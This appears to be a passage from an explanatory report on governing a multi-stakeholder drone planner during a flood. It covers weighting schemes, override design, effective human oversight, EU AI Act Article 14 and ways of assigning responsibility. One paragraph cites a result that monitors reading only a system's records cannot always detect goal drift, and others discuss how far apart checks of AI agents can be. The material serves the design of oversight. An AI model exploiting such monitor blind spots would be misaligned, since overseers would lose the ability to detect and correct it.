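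The method allows unequal weights, since a weight can multiply a party's rewards, but the more patient parties still gain influence over time. Suppose the drones fly every day for a week, each day has the same four plans, and the residents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.5 a day while the hospital and the operator use 0.9. On the first day, the residents' weight is 0.45 and Plan C wins. On the second day, their share of the discounted weights is 0.225 out of 0.72, or about 31%, and Plan A wins for the rest of the week. The residents may have discounted heavily because somebody needed insulin that night, but that person will need insulin again later in the week, when the residents have less influence over the plan.

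A board can avoid this by using one discount factor for everyone and recording urgency in the scores. This would also avoid a second problem. With different discount factors, the best strategy works only if the parties stick to the original schedule. If Alice and Bob recalculated every year with equal weights, the best plan would always be to wait two more years, and the hotel would never expand.

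### When values change

A county that used to worry mainly about cost may care more about remote villages after somebody dies in one. Nadisha-Marie Aliman, Leon Kester, Peter Werkhoven and other researchers in the Netherlands have proposed a socio-technological feedback loop to handle such changes. Society writes an ethical goal function, the formula that an AI system maximises, then observes the results and rewrites the formula. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) presents this updating partly as a defence against perverse instantiation, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way nobody wanted.

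Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, compare the updates to elections held at regular intervals. Their version of the loop has roughly these steps:

1. Agree how to judge the formula, for example by how satisfied people are with the system over time.
2. Agree which measurable factors may count.
3. Have each person divide a total weight of 1 among the factors they care about.
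4. Add up everybody's formulas.
5. Before the system goes live, show people simulated results, such as films or virtual reality, and measure how pleasant or unpleasant they find them.
6. Run the system, judge it by the agreed measure, and update the formula.

People don't have to agree on the weights, only on the factors, the method of adding up and the measure of success. Fixing that measure first is a good safeguard because nobody can later pick one that makes the system look good. But satisfaction can rise because a system serves people better or because they have got used to it. Aliman and Kester hope that moral views would also grow more alike in a society with high well-being, which would make these two causes even harder to tell apart.

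*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into four loops that run at different speeds. The last column applies them to the flood.

| Loop, slowest first | What people settle in it | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Laws and principles | A floor on access to insulin |
| Design | Roles, values and requirements | The board's weights and combination rule |
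| Development | Software, training and checks | The planner's code and the duty officer's training |
| Operation | Configuration, use and review | The night in November |

The slower loops set limits for the faster ones, and experience in the faster loops can lead people to revise the slower ones. Heijnen and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't settle questions of value that the design left open. They also point out that people tend to neglect the step between building a system and using it, when somebody has to configure it for a particular mission, and that methods for doing this are lacking. Their worked example, rapid-fire guns that protect the gate of a military base, illustrates the loop but doesn't test it. They wrote that they were still working out how to apply it to realistic cases.

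Researchers have tested parts of the loop. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* used a choice experiment with Dutch students to produce a formula of the kind the loop needs. The experiment also incorporated a little feedback, since the researchers had added environmental harm to the list of attributes after participants in earlier studies suggested it. In the new study, 23% of participants said environmental harm should never count. Only 19% thought the six attributes covered everything that mattered, and some said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

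*Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis (Gros, 2026), reports that people's moral priorities shifted from one situation to another, and that immersive formats led them to reason more about outcomes. This is a problem for any loop that relies on repeated surveys. If a second survey produces new weights, the public may have changed its mind, or the difference may come from replacing text with video. Gros describes the loop as a foundation for ongoing research. Nobody appears to have completed it by putting measured weights into a working system, judging the results and revising the weights.

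### Rules for revising the weights

Nor does anyone appear to have tested rules for changing weights while a joint plan is running. A county board could start with these.

| What has changed | Who may raise it | Evidence needed | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts, such as a road reopening | Anyone | A reading or record that others can check | At once, through the scores |
| A condition for which the board has already set different weights | Any stakeholder or the duty officer | Proof that the condition has occurred | At once |
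| How much a stakeholder ought to count | Any stakeholder, or the board at a yearly review | Shortfalls in past floods, a repeated survey or a new legal duty | After the current plan ends |
| The combination rule or a floor | As above | As above, plus a public hearing | After the current plan ends |

Many demands for new weights will turn out to be about facts. If a road to the village reopened and raised the residents' score to 60 under Plan A and 80 under Plan B, Plan A would win with 73.75, against 68.45 for B and 62.50 for C. The plan would change, but the residents' weight would stay at 0.45. Correcting a typo, such as 0.045 for 0.45, also restores the board's decision and shouldn't have to wait.

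The board can also decide in March that the hospital's weight will rise if its generator fails. This uses the useful part of Critch and Russell's idea, that people can agree on a change before they know whom it will favour. But the condition should describe a need rather than whose forecast was right. It should also be hard to fake, so an engineer's inspection is better evidence than the hospital's word.

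If a proposal would change how much somebody ought to count, a survey should repeat the earlier questions in the same format, with respondents chosen the same way. Whoever proposes the change should also publish the effect it would have had in the last few floods.

Such changes should wait because a plan often serves people in turn. Suppose the drones fly Plan C this week, which favors the village, and Plan A next week, which favors the hospital. If the board reopened the weights on Sunday, the village could argue for another week of Plan C after already having its good week. The hospital would then have good reason to refuse to go second in any future plan.

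People also judge less impartially once they know what they stand to gain. According to *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, people who adopt a self-driving car for themselves are likely to want it to favour their own interests more than they recommend for such cars in general. In the flood, every party knows which plan it prefers as soon as the planner returns the list. The board can make lobbying at that point useless by locking the weights when it approves a plan and applying any revision only to floods that begin at least a month after the vote. It can publish every request it receives in the meantime, and bar members with a stake in the outcome from voting on it. An overseer who stops a dangerous flight in an emergency should leave the weights unchanged.

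Locking the weights is easy to defend for one night but much harder for a plan that runs for a year, because a stakeholder whose weight is too low would be disadvantaged all that time. Long plans need review dates set in advance. At each review, the existing schedule should stand unless somebody shows a reason to change it. Otherwise the board could end up putting off the same decision every year, as the hotel owners did.

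## Designing an override that works

The board can lock its weights and still let the duty officer intervene on the night. Suppose the planner has chosen Plan C and the officer doubts it. The officer could change the weights and rerun the planner, pick another plan it has already computed, reassign one drone, or stop everything. The times below are rough estimates for two drones.

| Override | Time it needs | What it can break |
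|---|---|---|
| Change the weights and replan | Longest, because someone has to justify the new weights before the planner runs | The board's decision about who counts for how much, and the turn of anyone due to benefit later |
| Choose another computed plan | A few minutes to compare scores | The plan itself after take-off, because it starts from positions the drones have left |
| Change one drone's task | Seconds to order, plus a joint replan | The separation between drones, and any job that depended on the first drone |
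| Stop everything | Seconds to order, minutes to land | Every delivery, and the drones too if they have nowhere safe to go |

Changing the weights is a poor way to adjust the plan for a single night, because a small cut in the residents' weight can move the planner from Plan C straight to Plan A. The officer should be able to make only changes the board approved in advance.

Picking another computed plan is usually better, because the planner has already checked that the drones can fly it and the scores show what each party would gain or lose. But the officer can pick only from plans the planner has kept, and a planner that uses a weighted sum may not have kept Plan B.

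Giving even one drone a new task can invalidate the joint plan. Suppose both drones reload at the same pad, ten minutes apart. If the officer holds the first drone back for ten minutes to load more insulin, both will need the pad at the same time. The second drone's route was safe only because the first drone would be elsewhere. The officer's order should therefore go to the planner, which should find a new joint plan that includes it before either drone changes course.

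### Somewhere safe to wait

An override works only if the officer can notice the problem, decide what to do, get a new joint plan and put it into effect before the harm happens. Computing the plan may be the shortest of these steps. Anand and colleagues' fair search took at most 92 seconds on their small grid maps, though planning for a real flood could take longer. But a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers almost 1.4 kilometres in 92 seconds, so a plan that starts from its old position is out of date by the time it is ready. The planner has to predict where the drones will be when it finishes, or the drones have to wait.

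Waiting requires a safe holding state, in which every drone can wait without hitting another or running out of charge. Each drone might circle at its own height or land on its own pad. If a drone has 25 minutes of charge left and needs 12 to finish its flight, it can wait for 13. If the officer needs ten of those minutes and the planner needs two, one minute is left. Some stretches of a route, such as a long crossing over water, may have no safe holding state. The planner should avoid these stretches where it can and otherwise warn the officer before the drones enter one, because a drone ordered to stop there could be lost.

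The override also has to last. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) requires that a person's change take effect, and gives the example of a doctor who disputes a diagnosis, only for an algorithm to restore it. A joint planner could reverse the officer's choice by accident in the same way. If it replans every minute with the board's weights, it will return to Plan C a minute after the officer chooses B. The software should treat the officer's choice as a constraint with an end time, such as "fly Plan B until both drones have landed".

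### What an overseer needs

A working button is only part of what the officer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have four things:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
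- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the risk, the ways to intervene and the likely results.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable consideration.

Each can fail in ordinary ways. An officer with a broken stop button has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which only seems to offer influence. If the screen shows flight paths but not stakeholder scores, the officer cannot tell whom Plan C hurts. After six hours of watching uneventful flights, even a conscientious officer may be unable to keep paying attention. An officer who works for the drone company may hesitate to order an expensive extra flight. Time pressure can remove both knowledge and power, because the chance to act may pass before the officer understands a warning.

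*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on job design research to suggest that overseers who identify with their role will see their contribution as meaningful, and that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop someone with a conflicting interest from doing the job badly.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "enough" knowledge vague, since an overseer needs to know different things for a factory robot than for a university admissions system. This makes their definition widely usable, but a county still has to test whether its own officer knows enough.

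### An experiment with a delivery drone

Software can make an overseer's job easier by removing dangerous options, but the overseer then has less to decide. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. The researchers recruited 280 people online and kept data from 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, a low battery or an obstacle. When the video ended, six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing at once. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

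A simulated AI system greyed out some of the actions, so each participant could choose from six, four, two or only one of them throughout the experiment. In the first nine situations, only one action would save the drone, and the system always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible they, the system and its developer were for that crash.

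The people with a single option felt less responsible than the others and less able to have foreseen or prevented the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between any of the groups. The paper's abstract reports the same for the AI system, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

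The single-option group also decided faster and was the only group with significantly higher accuracy. That accuracy doesn't show better judgment, because their one option was correct in all nine scored rounds. They could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time.

More surprisingly, cutting six options to two didn't clearly help. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a fuller report of the same experiment, suggests why. The wrong actions that stayed selectable were the ones people had chosen most often in an earlier study, so the software removed mistakes few people would have made and kept the tempting ones. A system that removed tempting mistakes might do better. In one of the report's statistical models, people with six options did about 15 percentage points worse than people with two in the first round, but the gap had almost closed by the ninth. The same model implies that people with two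 options were right about half the time in the first round, no better than chance.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options as long as people keep a meaningful choice. They warn against pseudo-choices and say participants felt responsible only when their choice was meaningful. But participants rated their responsibility after a crash that no action could have prevented, so nobody had a meaningful choice in that round. People with several useless buttons still felt more responsible than people with one. Nine earlier rounds in which the choice did matter may explain this difference. Even so, the result suggests that an employer could make overseers feel responsible without giving them any real power.

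The participants were probably new to flying drones, and nothing real was at stake. They also faced ten emergencies within about 40 minutes, whereas a duty officer might wait months for one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about boredom, which may be the harder problem.

### When people override wrongly

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the policies also make faulty algorithms look legitimate, create a false sense of security and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability. He would rather have institutions oversee the use of algorithms than rely on the person using them.

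People can fail by intervening too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of seeking information and thinking it through. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely with reliable systems, because it makes sense to focus elsewhere when the system is nearly always right. They also cite research in which people overrode accurate or fair outputs because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much. Some people may override a system to feel needed. But in other studies, human operators have caught real errors, and Sterz and colleagues think it would be wrong to give up on oversight altogether.

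The drone experiment gives a limited measure of how often people override wrongly. Across the four groups, participants deliberately rejected every available action in 50 of 2,800 decisions (the figure in the paper's discussion is 44). The single-option group made 22 of these rejections, about 3% of its decisions. In nine of the ten rounds, rejecting the one action offered meant losing a drone that the AI would have saved. The 3% rate probably understates how often a duty officer would override a good plan, because these participants had no alternative to switch to.

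Some overrides never appear in a log because people make them by manipulating the system's inputs. *Give Me a Choice* describes a case study of loan officers whose job was to enter information into an AI system and pass its decision on to applicants. They began manipulating the inputs to get the decisions they wanted. A duty officer could do the same by reporting that a dry landing site was flooded. The planner would then compute every party's score from false information, and the board would have no record of an override. Overriding the planner openly should therefore take less effort than falsifying its inputs.

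Even a fairly skilled officer will wrongly override many good plans if bad plans are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 plans, 50 are bad, and the officer overrides 60% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. The officer therefore overrides 30 bad plans and 95 good ones.

| | Officer overrides | Officer lets it fly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Good plans | 95 | 855 | 950 |
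| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 overrides, or 24%, are right. Catching all 50 bad plans would raise this share to 34%, while halving the number of wrong overrides would raise it to 39%. Good plans far outnumber bad ones, so mistakenly overriding even a small share of them produces more wrong overrides than right ones.

The officer may still be worth having. Suppose a right override saves 40 points on the board's weighted sum and a wrong one loses 10. The 30 right overrides then save 1,200 points and the 95 wrong ones lose 950. If a wrong override loses 15 points instead, the total loss is 1,425 and the planner would do better alone. To know which case it is in, the county needs to measure its officers' error rates, for example by giving them old flood plans with known mistakes mixed in.

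### Fewer wrong overrides

Triggers can reduce the number of good plans the officer has to judge. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses minimum stakeholder scores to make a car replan, as in the overtaking simulation described earlier. The flood planner could use the same test to alert the officer. It could also send an alert when a plan only narrowly beats the next best or when the river forecast changes suddenly.

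Suppose the triggers flag 80% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. The officer then sees 40 bad plans and 95 good ones. With the same error rates as before, the officer makes 24 right overrides and between 9 and 10 wrong ones, so about 72% are right. Six more bad plans get through than when the officer reviewed everything, but the officer has over seven times as long for each plan. If the extra time raised the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the officer would make 32 right overrides, compared with 30 when reviewing everything. In practice the gain may be smaller, because a good plan that is odd enough to be flagged may look odd to the officer too.

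Triggers also can't reveal information that is missing from the system's records. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If a system's records would look identical whether or not it had drifted from its goal, no monitor that reads only those records can always tell whether it has drifted, and adding more monitors of the same records doesn't help. For example, if a landing site has flooded since the last survey, the planner's records look the same as if it had stayed dry, so someone has to phone the village or look at a new photograph.

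Random sampling covers part of this gap. In the example, 865 plans raise no flag, and 10 of them are bad. Checking one in ten would turn up about one bad plan, so sampling prevents very little harm directly. It is useful because the county can use the results to estimate how much its triggers miss. The checks need outside information, because otherwise they will miss the same plans the triggers did.

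An override threshold can help the officer with doubtful cases. If leaving a bad plan in place loses b points and wrongly overriding a good one loses c, overriding is worthwhile when the probability that the plan is bad exceeds c/(b + c). If b is 40 and c is 10, the threshold is 20%. The officer's probability estimates may be inaccurate, so the county should compare them with what later happened. It could also require a written reason for each override, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people may then let a bad plan pass because they can't explain their doubts well enough for a report. Requiring a reason for approving flagged plans as well would reduce that pressure.

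More time helps only if the officer uses it to think independently. Sterz and colleagues describe evidence that seeing a system's answer first draws people's judgement towards it. Officers could instead study the plans and their scores before learning which plan the planner chose, though people tend to like a system less when it forces them to think first. Sterz and colleagues also describe a method in which software offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the software acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, restricting people to the set made the joint decisions more accurate. The flood planner could present plans this way if past floods provided enough data to check the probability.

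### Whom an override favours

An override is a choice between plans, so it can favour a stakeholder just as an objective can. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme case of a racist overseer who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Well-meant overrides can also favour one stakeholder. The hospital has the officer's phone number, but the cut-off village may have no signal, so an officer who responds sympathetically to every call could favour the hospital all winter without meaning to.

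The software should score an override the same way it scores any plan. For example, an override that stops everything might score 45 for the hospital (which has some supplies left), 20 for the residents, and 95 for the operator (which saves the cost of flying).

| Change | Hospital | Residents | Operator | Weighted sum, board's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From C to B | +20 | −38 | +18 | 62.50 to 55.85 |
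| From C to A | +50 | −70 | +40 | 62.50 to 55.75 |
| From C to stopping | +5 | −70 | +55 | 62.50 to 47.50 |

Here, stopping hurts the village as much as switching to Plan A does, even though it may feel cautious, and the operator gains most. Stopping is still right if Plan C would make the drones collide. In that case, the score for Plan C is wrong, and the officer should compare stopping with what Plan C would really do.

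The screen should show these changes before the officer confirms an override, but the software shouldn't block an override because of a low score. The officer may be overriding because the scores are wrong, and needing the planner's approval would leave the officer little real choice. If the officer's order would make two drones collide, though, the software should hold both while the planner finds a safe way to carry out the order. When there is no time to compare scores, the officer should act first and the county can score the decision afterwards.

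One override rarely proves anything about an officer's preferences. The board should add up the changes for each stakeholder over a season, including cases where the officer considered an override but decided against it. If switches from C to B have left the residents 38 points worse off on ten separate nights, either the officers are favouring someone or the board's weights don't reflect what people think is right when they see the actual plans. The second possibility is a reason to reconsider the weights at the next review.

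### When agents outnumber overseers

One officer can easily watch two drones. But if the officer supervised 100 drones separately, and each needed a decision every half hour, that would mean 200 decisions an hour, with 18 seconds for each. Participants in the drone experiment had 17 seconds between the warning and the deadline, and they handled one drone at a time.

Software development already has this problem on a large scale. Li and colleagues cite Google's 2026 statement that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. Google's own figure doesn't show how many changes each engineer reviews or how carefully. But approval can easily become a formality when output grows faster than the number of reviewers, and Li and colleagues think checking is already falling behind.

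They offer a formula for how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with a probability of at least p, given that all the earlier steps were correct, then L steps in a row are all correct with a probability of at least p^L. To keep that above a target τ, the number of steps between checks can be at most

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, a check can wait for 13 steps. With a target of 0.9, it can wait for only two. Raising p to 0.99 extends that to ten, so a more reliable system can free more of an overseer's time than a faster overseer can.

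The formula doesn't show that frequent checks always reduce the risk of a wrong final result. In Li and colleagues' example of a 100-step task, each check repairs a faulty state with a probability of 0.99. With checks 13 steps apart, the chance that at least one of the eight checks fails is at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, the chance of failure is at most 1.0%, because only one check can fail. The model assumes that the final check can repair anything, which may be true of a draft report but not of insulin delivered to the wrong place. The better reason for earlier checks is that some actions can't be undone, and Li and colleagues recommend a check before each one. For the drones, that means checking before take-off and before releasing a package.

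Another response is to have people set goals and limits instead of supervising each movement. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for military robots. Hepworth and colleagues argue that "control" suggests micromanagement as robots become more numerous and autonomous, and that a commander should state the intent, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk. The emergency board already does something similar when it sets weights and floors. But commanders rely on subordinates who understand why they gave an order, and a drone that doesn't understand why the village matters won't notice that the landing site has moved. The paper marks several principles of military command as only partly applicable to machines.

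Liu and Xu propose matching human involvement to risk. Systems could handle routine, low-risk tasks alone, propose decisions under supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support a human's decision when it is high. This gives reviewers more time for the riskier cases, but someone has to classify the tasks, and a decision about one household's water may look routine on its own but not when it is repeated a hundred times.

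Joint plans make options easier to compare because the work grows with the number of stakeholders and plans, not the number of drones. An officer can compare three joint plans by looking at three scores for each, whether the plans involve two drones or two hundred. However, the officer must trust the scores. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disasters, Longo (2026) warns that operators see information that software has already filtered and ranked. Needs that are hard to measure can disappear before anyone sees the table. Longo also describes how a legal duty of oversight can shrink to a prompt that the operator must confirm, which leaves the operator formally responsible but with little chance to object.

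### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Article 14 says that providers, who develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

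- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that the stop procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For drones that share airspace, a sensible reading is a safe state for all of them together, because a button that stops each drone in a way that is safe for that drone alone could still put two of them on the same landing pad.

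Most of these requirements concern power and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues find little in them about fitting intentions, which the law doesn't regulate directly, and note that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides the work of countering automation bias between the provider and that organisation. The list also covers the risk of relying on a system too much but not the risk of overriding it wrongly, which was the more common mistake in the base-rate example. An overseer warned only about relying on the system too much might intervene more often and do more harm.

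These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It took effect six days before the first duties for high-risk systems would have begun. The new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections include Article 14.

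| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

It's unclear which date would apply to the flood planner, or whether either would. *Give Me a Choice* interprets Annex I as covering autonomous drones, but adds that legal certainty will come only later. The Omnibus also amends the EU's separate aviation regulation. A county that buys a planner now will probably still be using it when the duties begin, so it would do well to write the override, the holding state and the tests of its officers into the contract.

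## Assigning responsibility for the plan

In December the cut-off village asks why it got so little help. Suppose that this time the board had given all three parties equal weights and set no floor, so on the November night the planner returned Plan A. The duty officer had ten minutes to decide and let it go ahead, and the residents scored 20. If the board had set a floor of 50, only Plan B would have passed. The officer could also have overridden the planner and chosen Plan B. The residents would have scored 52 under that plan, so either the board or the officer could have prevented their 32-point loss.

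### What the village is asking

When the village asks who is responsible, it may be asking who caused the loss, who must account for it, who is morally responsible or who is legally responsible. Moral responsibility depends on what a person knew, what they could have done and what they had a duty to do. Legal responsibility depends on the liability that a statute, contract or court assigns to a role, so the county might owe compensation even if nobody on its staff behaved badly. Someone may also have to account for the loss and turn out to have done nothing wrong.

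Accountability is the hardest of these terms to define. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Most involve a relationship between someone who gives an account and someone entitled to demand one, and the process has three phases. First, the board and the officer report what they did. The village then questions them, and they justify themselves. Finally, somebody reaches a judgement and may order a remedy, such as compensation, a sanction or a change to prevent a repeat. If the village can ask questions but nobody can order a remedy, the village has only a soft form of accountability.

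### Is there a responsibility gap?

The village may find that nobody meets the conditions for blame. People usually hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, which makes sense while that person can predict its behavior. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that nobody can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns will behave, so its manufacturer and operator can't be morally responsible or liable for it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility can't bridge.

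Later papers describe other ways a responsibility gap could arise. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to crime. An AI system has no legal personhood or intent, its developer may have been unable to foresee what it did, and when many agents interact there may be no single culprit. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI agents that have no human operator. If people deploy them on a large scale, much economic activity could have no responsible party.

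Others think the problem is exaggerated. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga's *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Peter Königs argues that existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty, while Daniel Tigard emphasises a forward-looking responsibility to put things right. Li and colleagues describe a case in which an Air Canada chatbot wrongly assured a customer that they could apply for a cheaper fare after travelling. The airline said the chatbot, not the company, should be held responsible, but a tribunal disagreed.

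The Air Canada case shows that an organisation can owe compensation for a machine's mistake, but it doesn't refute Matthias on blame, because people can owe compensation for harm they didn't foresee. Criminal punishment usually requires a guilty state of mind, so a responsibility gap is more plausible there. But deploying an unpredictable machine is still a choice, and a developer who can't predict which plans will go wrong may know that some will.

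Matthias's argument fits the flood planner poorly because the planner doesn't learn, and anyone with the scores can work out that it will choose A whenever the residents' weight is below 0.391. The danger is that the board and the officer can each blame the other, which ethicists call the problem of many hands.

### Meaningful human control

One response is to design the system so that somebody can deserve responsibility for it. The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and in 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate them:

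- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, its capabilities and its possible effects.

They compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should respond to temperature but not to humidity. With equal weights, the flood planner does badly on this test. If Plan A left the village with a score of 0 instead of 20, its unweighted sum would fall from 190 to 170, which only ties with B and C. So the village's suffering under Plan A, however severe, could never by itself push A below the other plans.

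Tracing has a different weakness, because the person who understands the system may have no power over it. A developer who knew exactly what equal weights would do to the village could satisfy the condition even if the board never consulted them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore propose four further properties:

- People define the situations in which the system may operate, morally as well as technically.
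- The people and the software have compatible pictures of the task and of who is in control.
- Nobody's responsibility exceeds their authority, and nobody's authority exceeds their ability.
- Explicit links connect the system's actions to decisions by people who knew they were morally responsible.

The third property is the most useful in the flood case. If the officer's screen shows only flight paths, the county can't fairly hold the officer responsible for failing to notice the village's score. Final authority isn't enough, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate with a manager who merely signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations.

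The properties still don't determine whose reasons the planner should track when the hospital's reasons conflict with the village's. Somebody has to decide that by setting the weights, so any account of who controlled the plan should include them.

### Blame for the nearest person

When a system fails, blame can fall on a person who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish examined the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, attention focused on the human operators' mistakes, although the design of the control room or the cockpit automation had limited what they could understand and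 do.

Two case studies show that this can happen, but not how often. The conditions for it are present in the flood, because the officer's approval is logged with a time, while the board's decision is eight months old. The officer may even accept the blame, since participants in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues felt responsible for a crash that none of their options could have prevented.

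### Measuring who made a difference

Formal measures can help an inquiry look beyond the person closest to the outcome. The simplest is the but-for test, under which an action or omission is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The residents would have scored 52 with either the floor or the override, so both omissions count as causes under this test.

The test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If a committee votes 11–0, no member's vote changed the result, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused it. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility to handle such cases:

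degree = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this person. In the 11–0 vote, five other members would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each member's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a degree of 1. The board and the officer also have a degree of 1 each, because the outcome already depended on both of them.

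Degrees don't have to add up to anything, so they can't divide a compensation bill. For that, an inquiry could use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a group produces together. The calculation starts from a night on which nobody failed, adds the omissions one at a time and records how much each increases the loss. It then averages over every possible order:

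φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [L(P ∪ {i}) − L(P)].

Here n is the number of parties, P is the set of parties whose omissions come before i's in a given order, and L is the loss when only those parties fail. In the flood, one omission alone causes the residents no loss, because the other safeguard still works.

| Order of the omissions | Loss added by the board | Loss added by the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Board first | 0 | 32 |
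| Officer first | 32 | 0 |
| Average | 16 | 16 |

Parker and colleagues classify responsibility by kind instead of measuring it. A person is actively responsible for an avoidable outcome if their actions guaranteed it whatever the others did. They are passively responsible if they could have prevented it, given what everyone else did. They are contributively responsible if they belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome and the rest of the group could not have guaranteed it without them.

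In their example of contributive responsibility, three men push a car off a cliff, though it takes only two. No man guaranteed the fall alone and none could have prevented it by stopping, so nobody is actively or passively responsible, but all three are contributively responsible. Parker and colleagues prove that at least one agent bears contributive responsibility for any outcome that wasn't inevitable. Responsibility in this causal sense therefore never has a gap, though the responsible agent may be a drone.

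The next table shows all these measures for the flood and two variations. In the first, an override needs two officers to agree, and both refuse. In the second, the inquiry looks only at what people did in November and takes the board's rules as given.

| Case | Party | But-for cause? | Degree | Shapley share | Kind of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Board | Yes | 1 | 16 | Passive and contributive |
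| Original | Officer | Yes | 1 | 16 | Passive and contributive |
| Two officers must agree | Board | Yes | 1 | 21.3 | Passive and contributive |
| Two officers must agree | Each officer | No | 1/2 | 5.3 | Contributive only |
| Inquiry covers November only | Officer | Yes | 1 | 32 | Active, passive and contributive |

The last row is a numerical example of Elish's crumple zone. The officer did the same thing as in the original case, but is now held responsible for the entire loss and counts as having guaranteed it, because the inquiry starts after the board's choice and takes that choice as given. Whoever sets the terms of an inquiry should therefore justify its starting date as carefully as its findings.

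The choice of comparison also changes the shares. Suppose the inquiry thinks the board should have given the residents a weight of 0.45, which would have selected Plan C, with a score of 90. The total loss is then 70. If only the board fails, the officer switches to B and the residents lose 38. If only the officer fails, the residents lose nothing. The board's Shapley share rises to 54, while the officer's stays at 16.

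A degree of 1 is useful for finding safeguards that would have worked alone, and the county should review both of them before the next flood. Shapley shares are useful for dividing a cost among parties who already agree on who is on the list and what each should have done. Neither measure settles blame, because both ignore duties, excuses and time pressure. For example, an officer's Shapley share would be 16 whether the officer had ten seconds or ten minutes.

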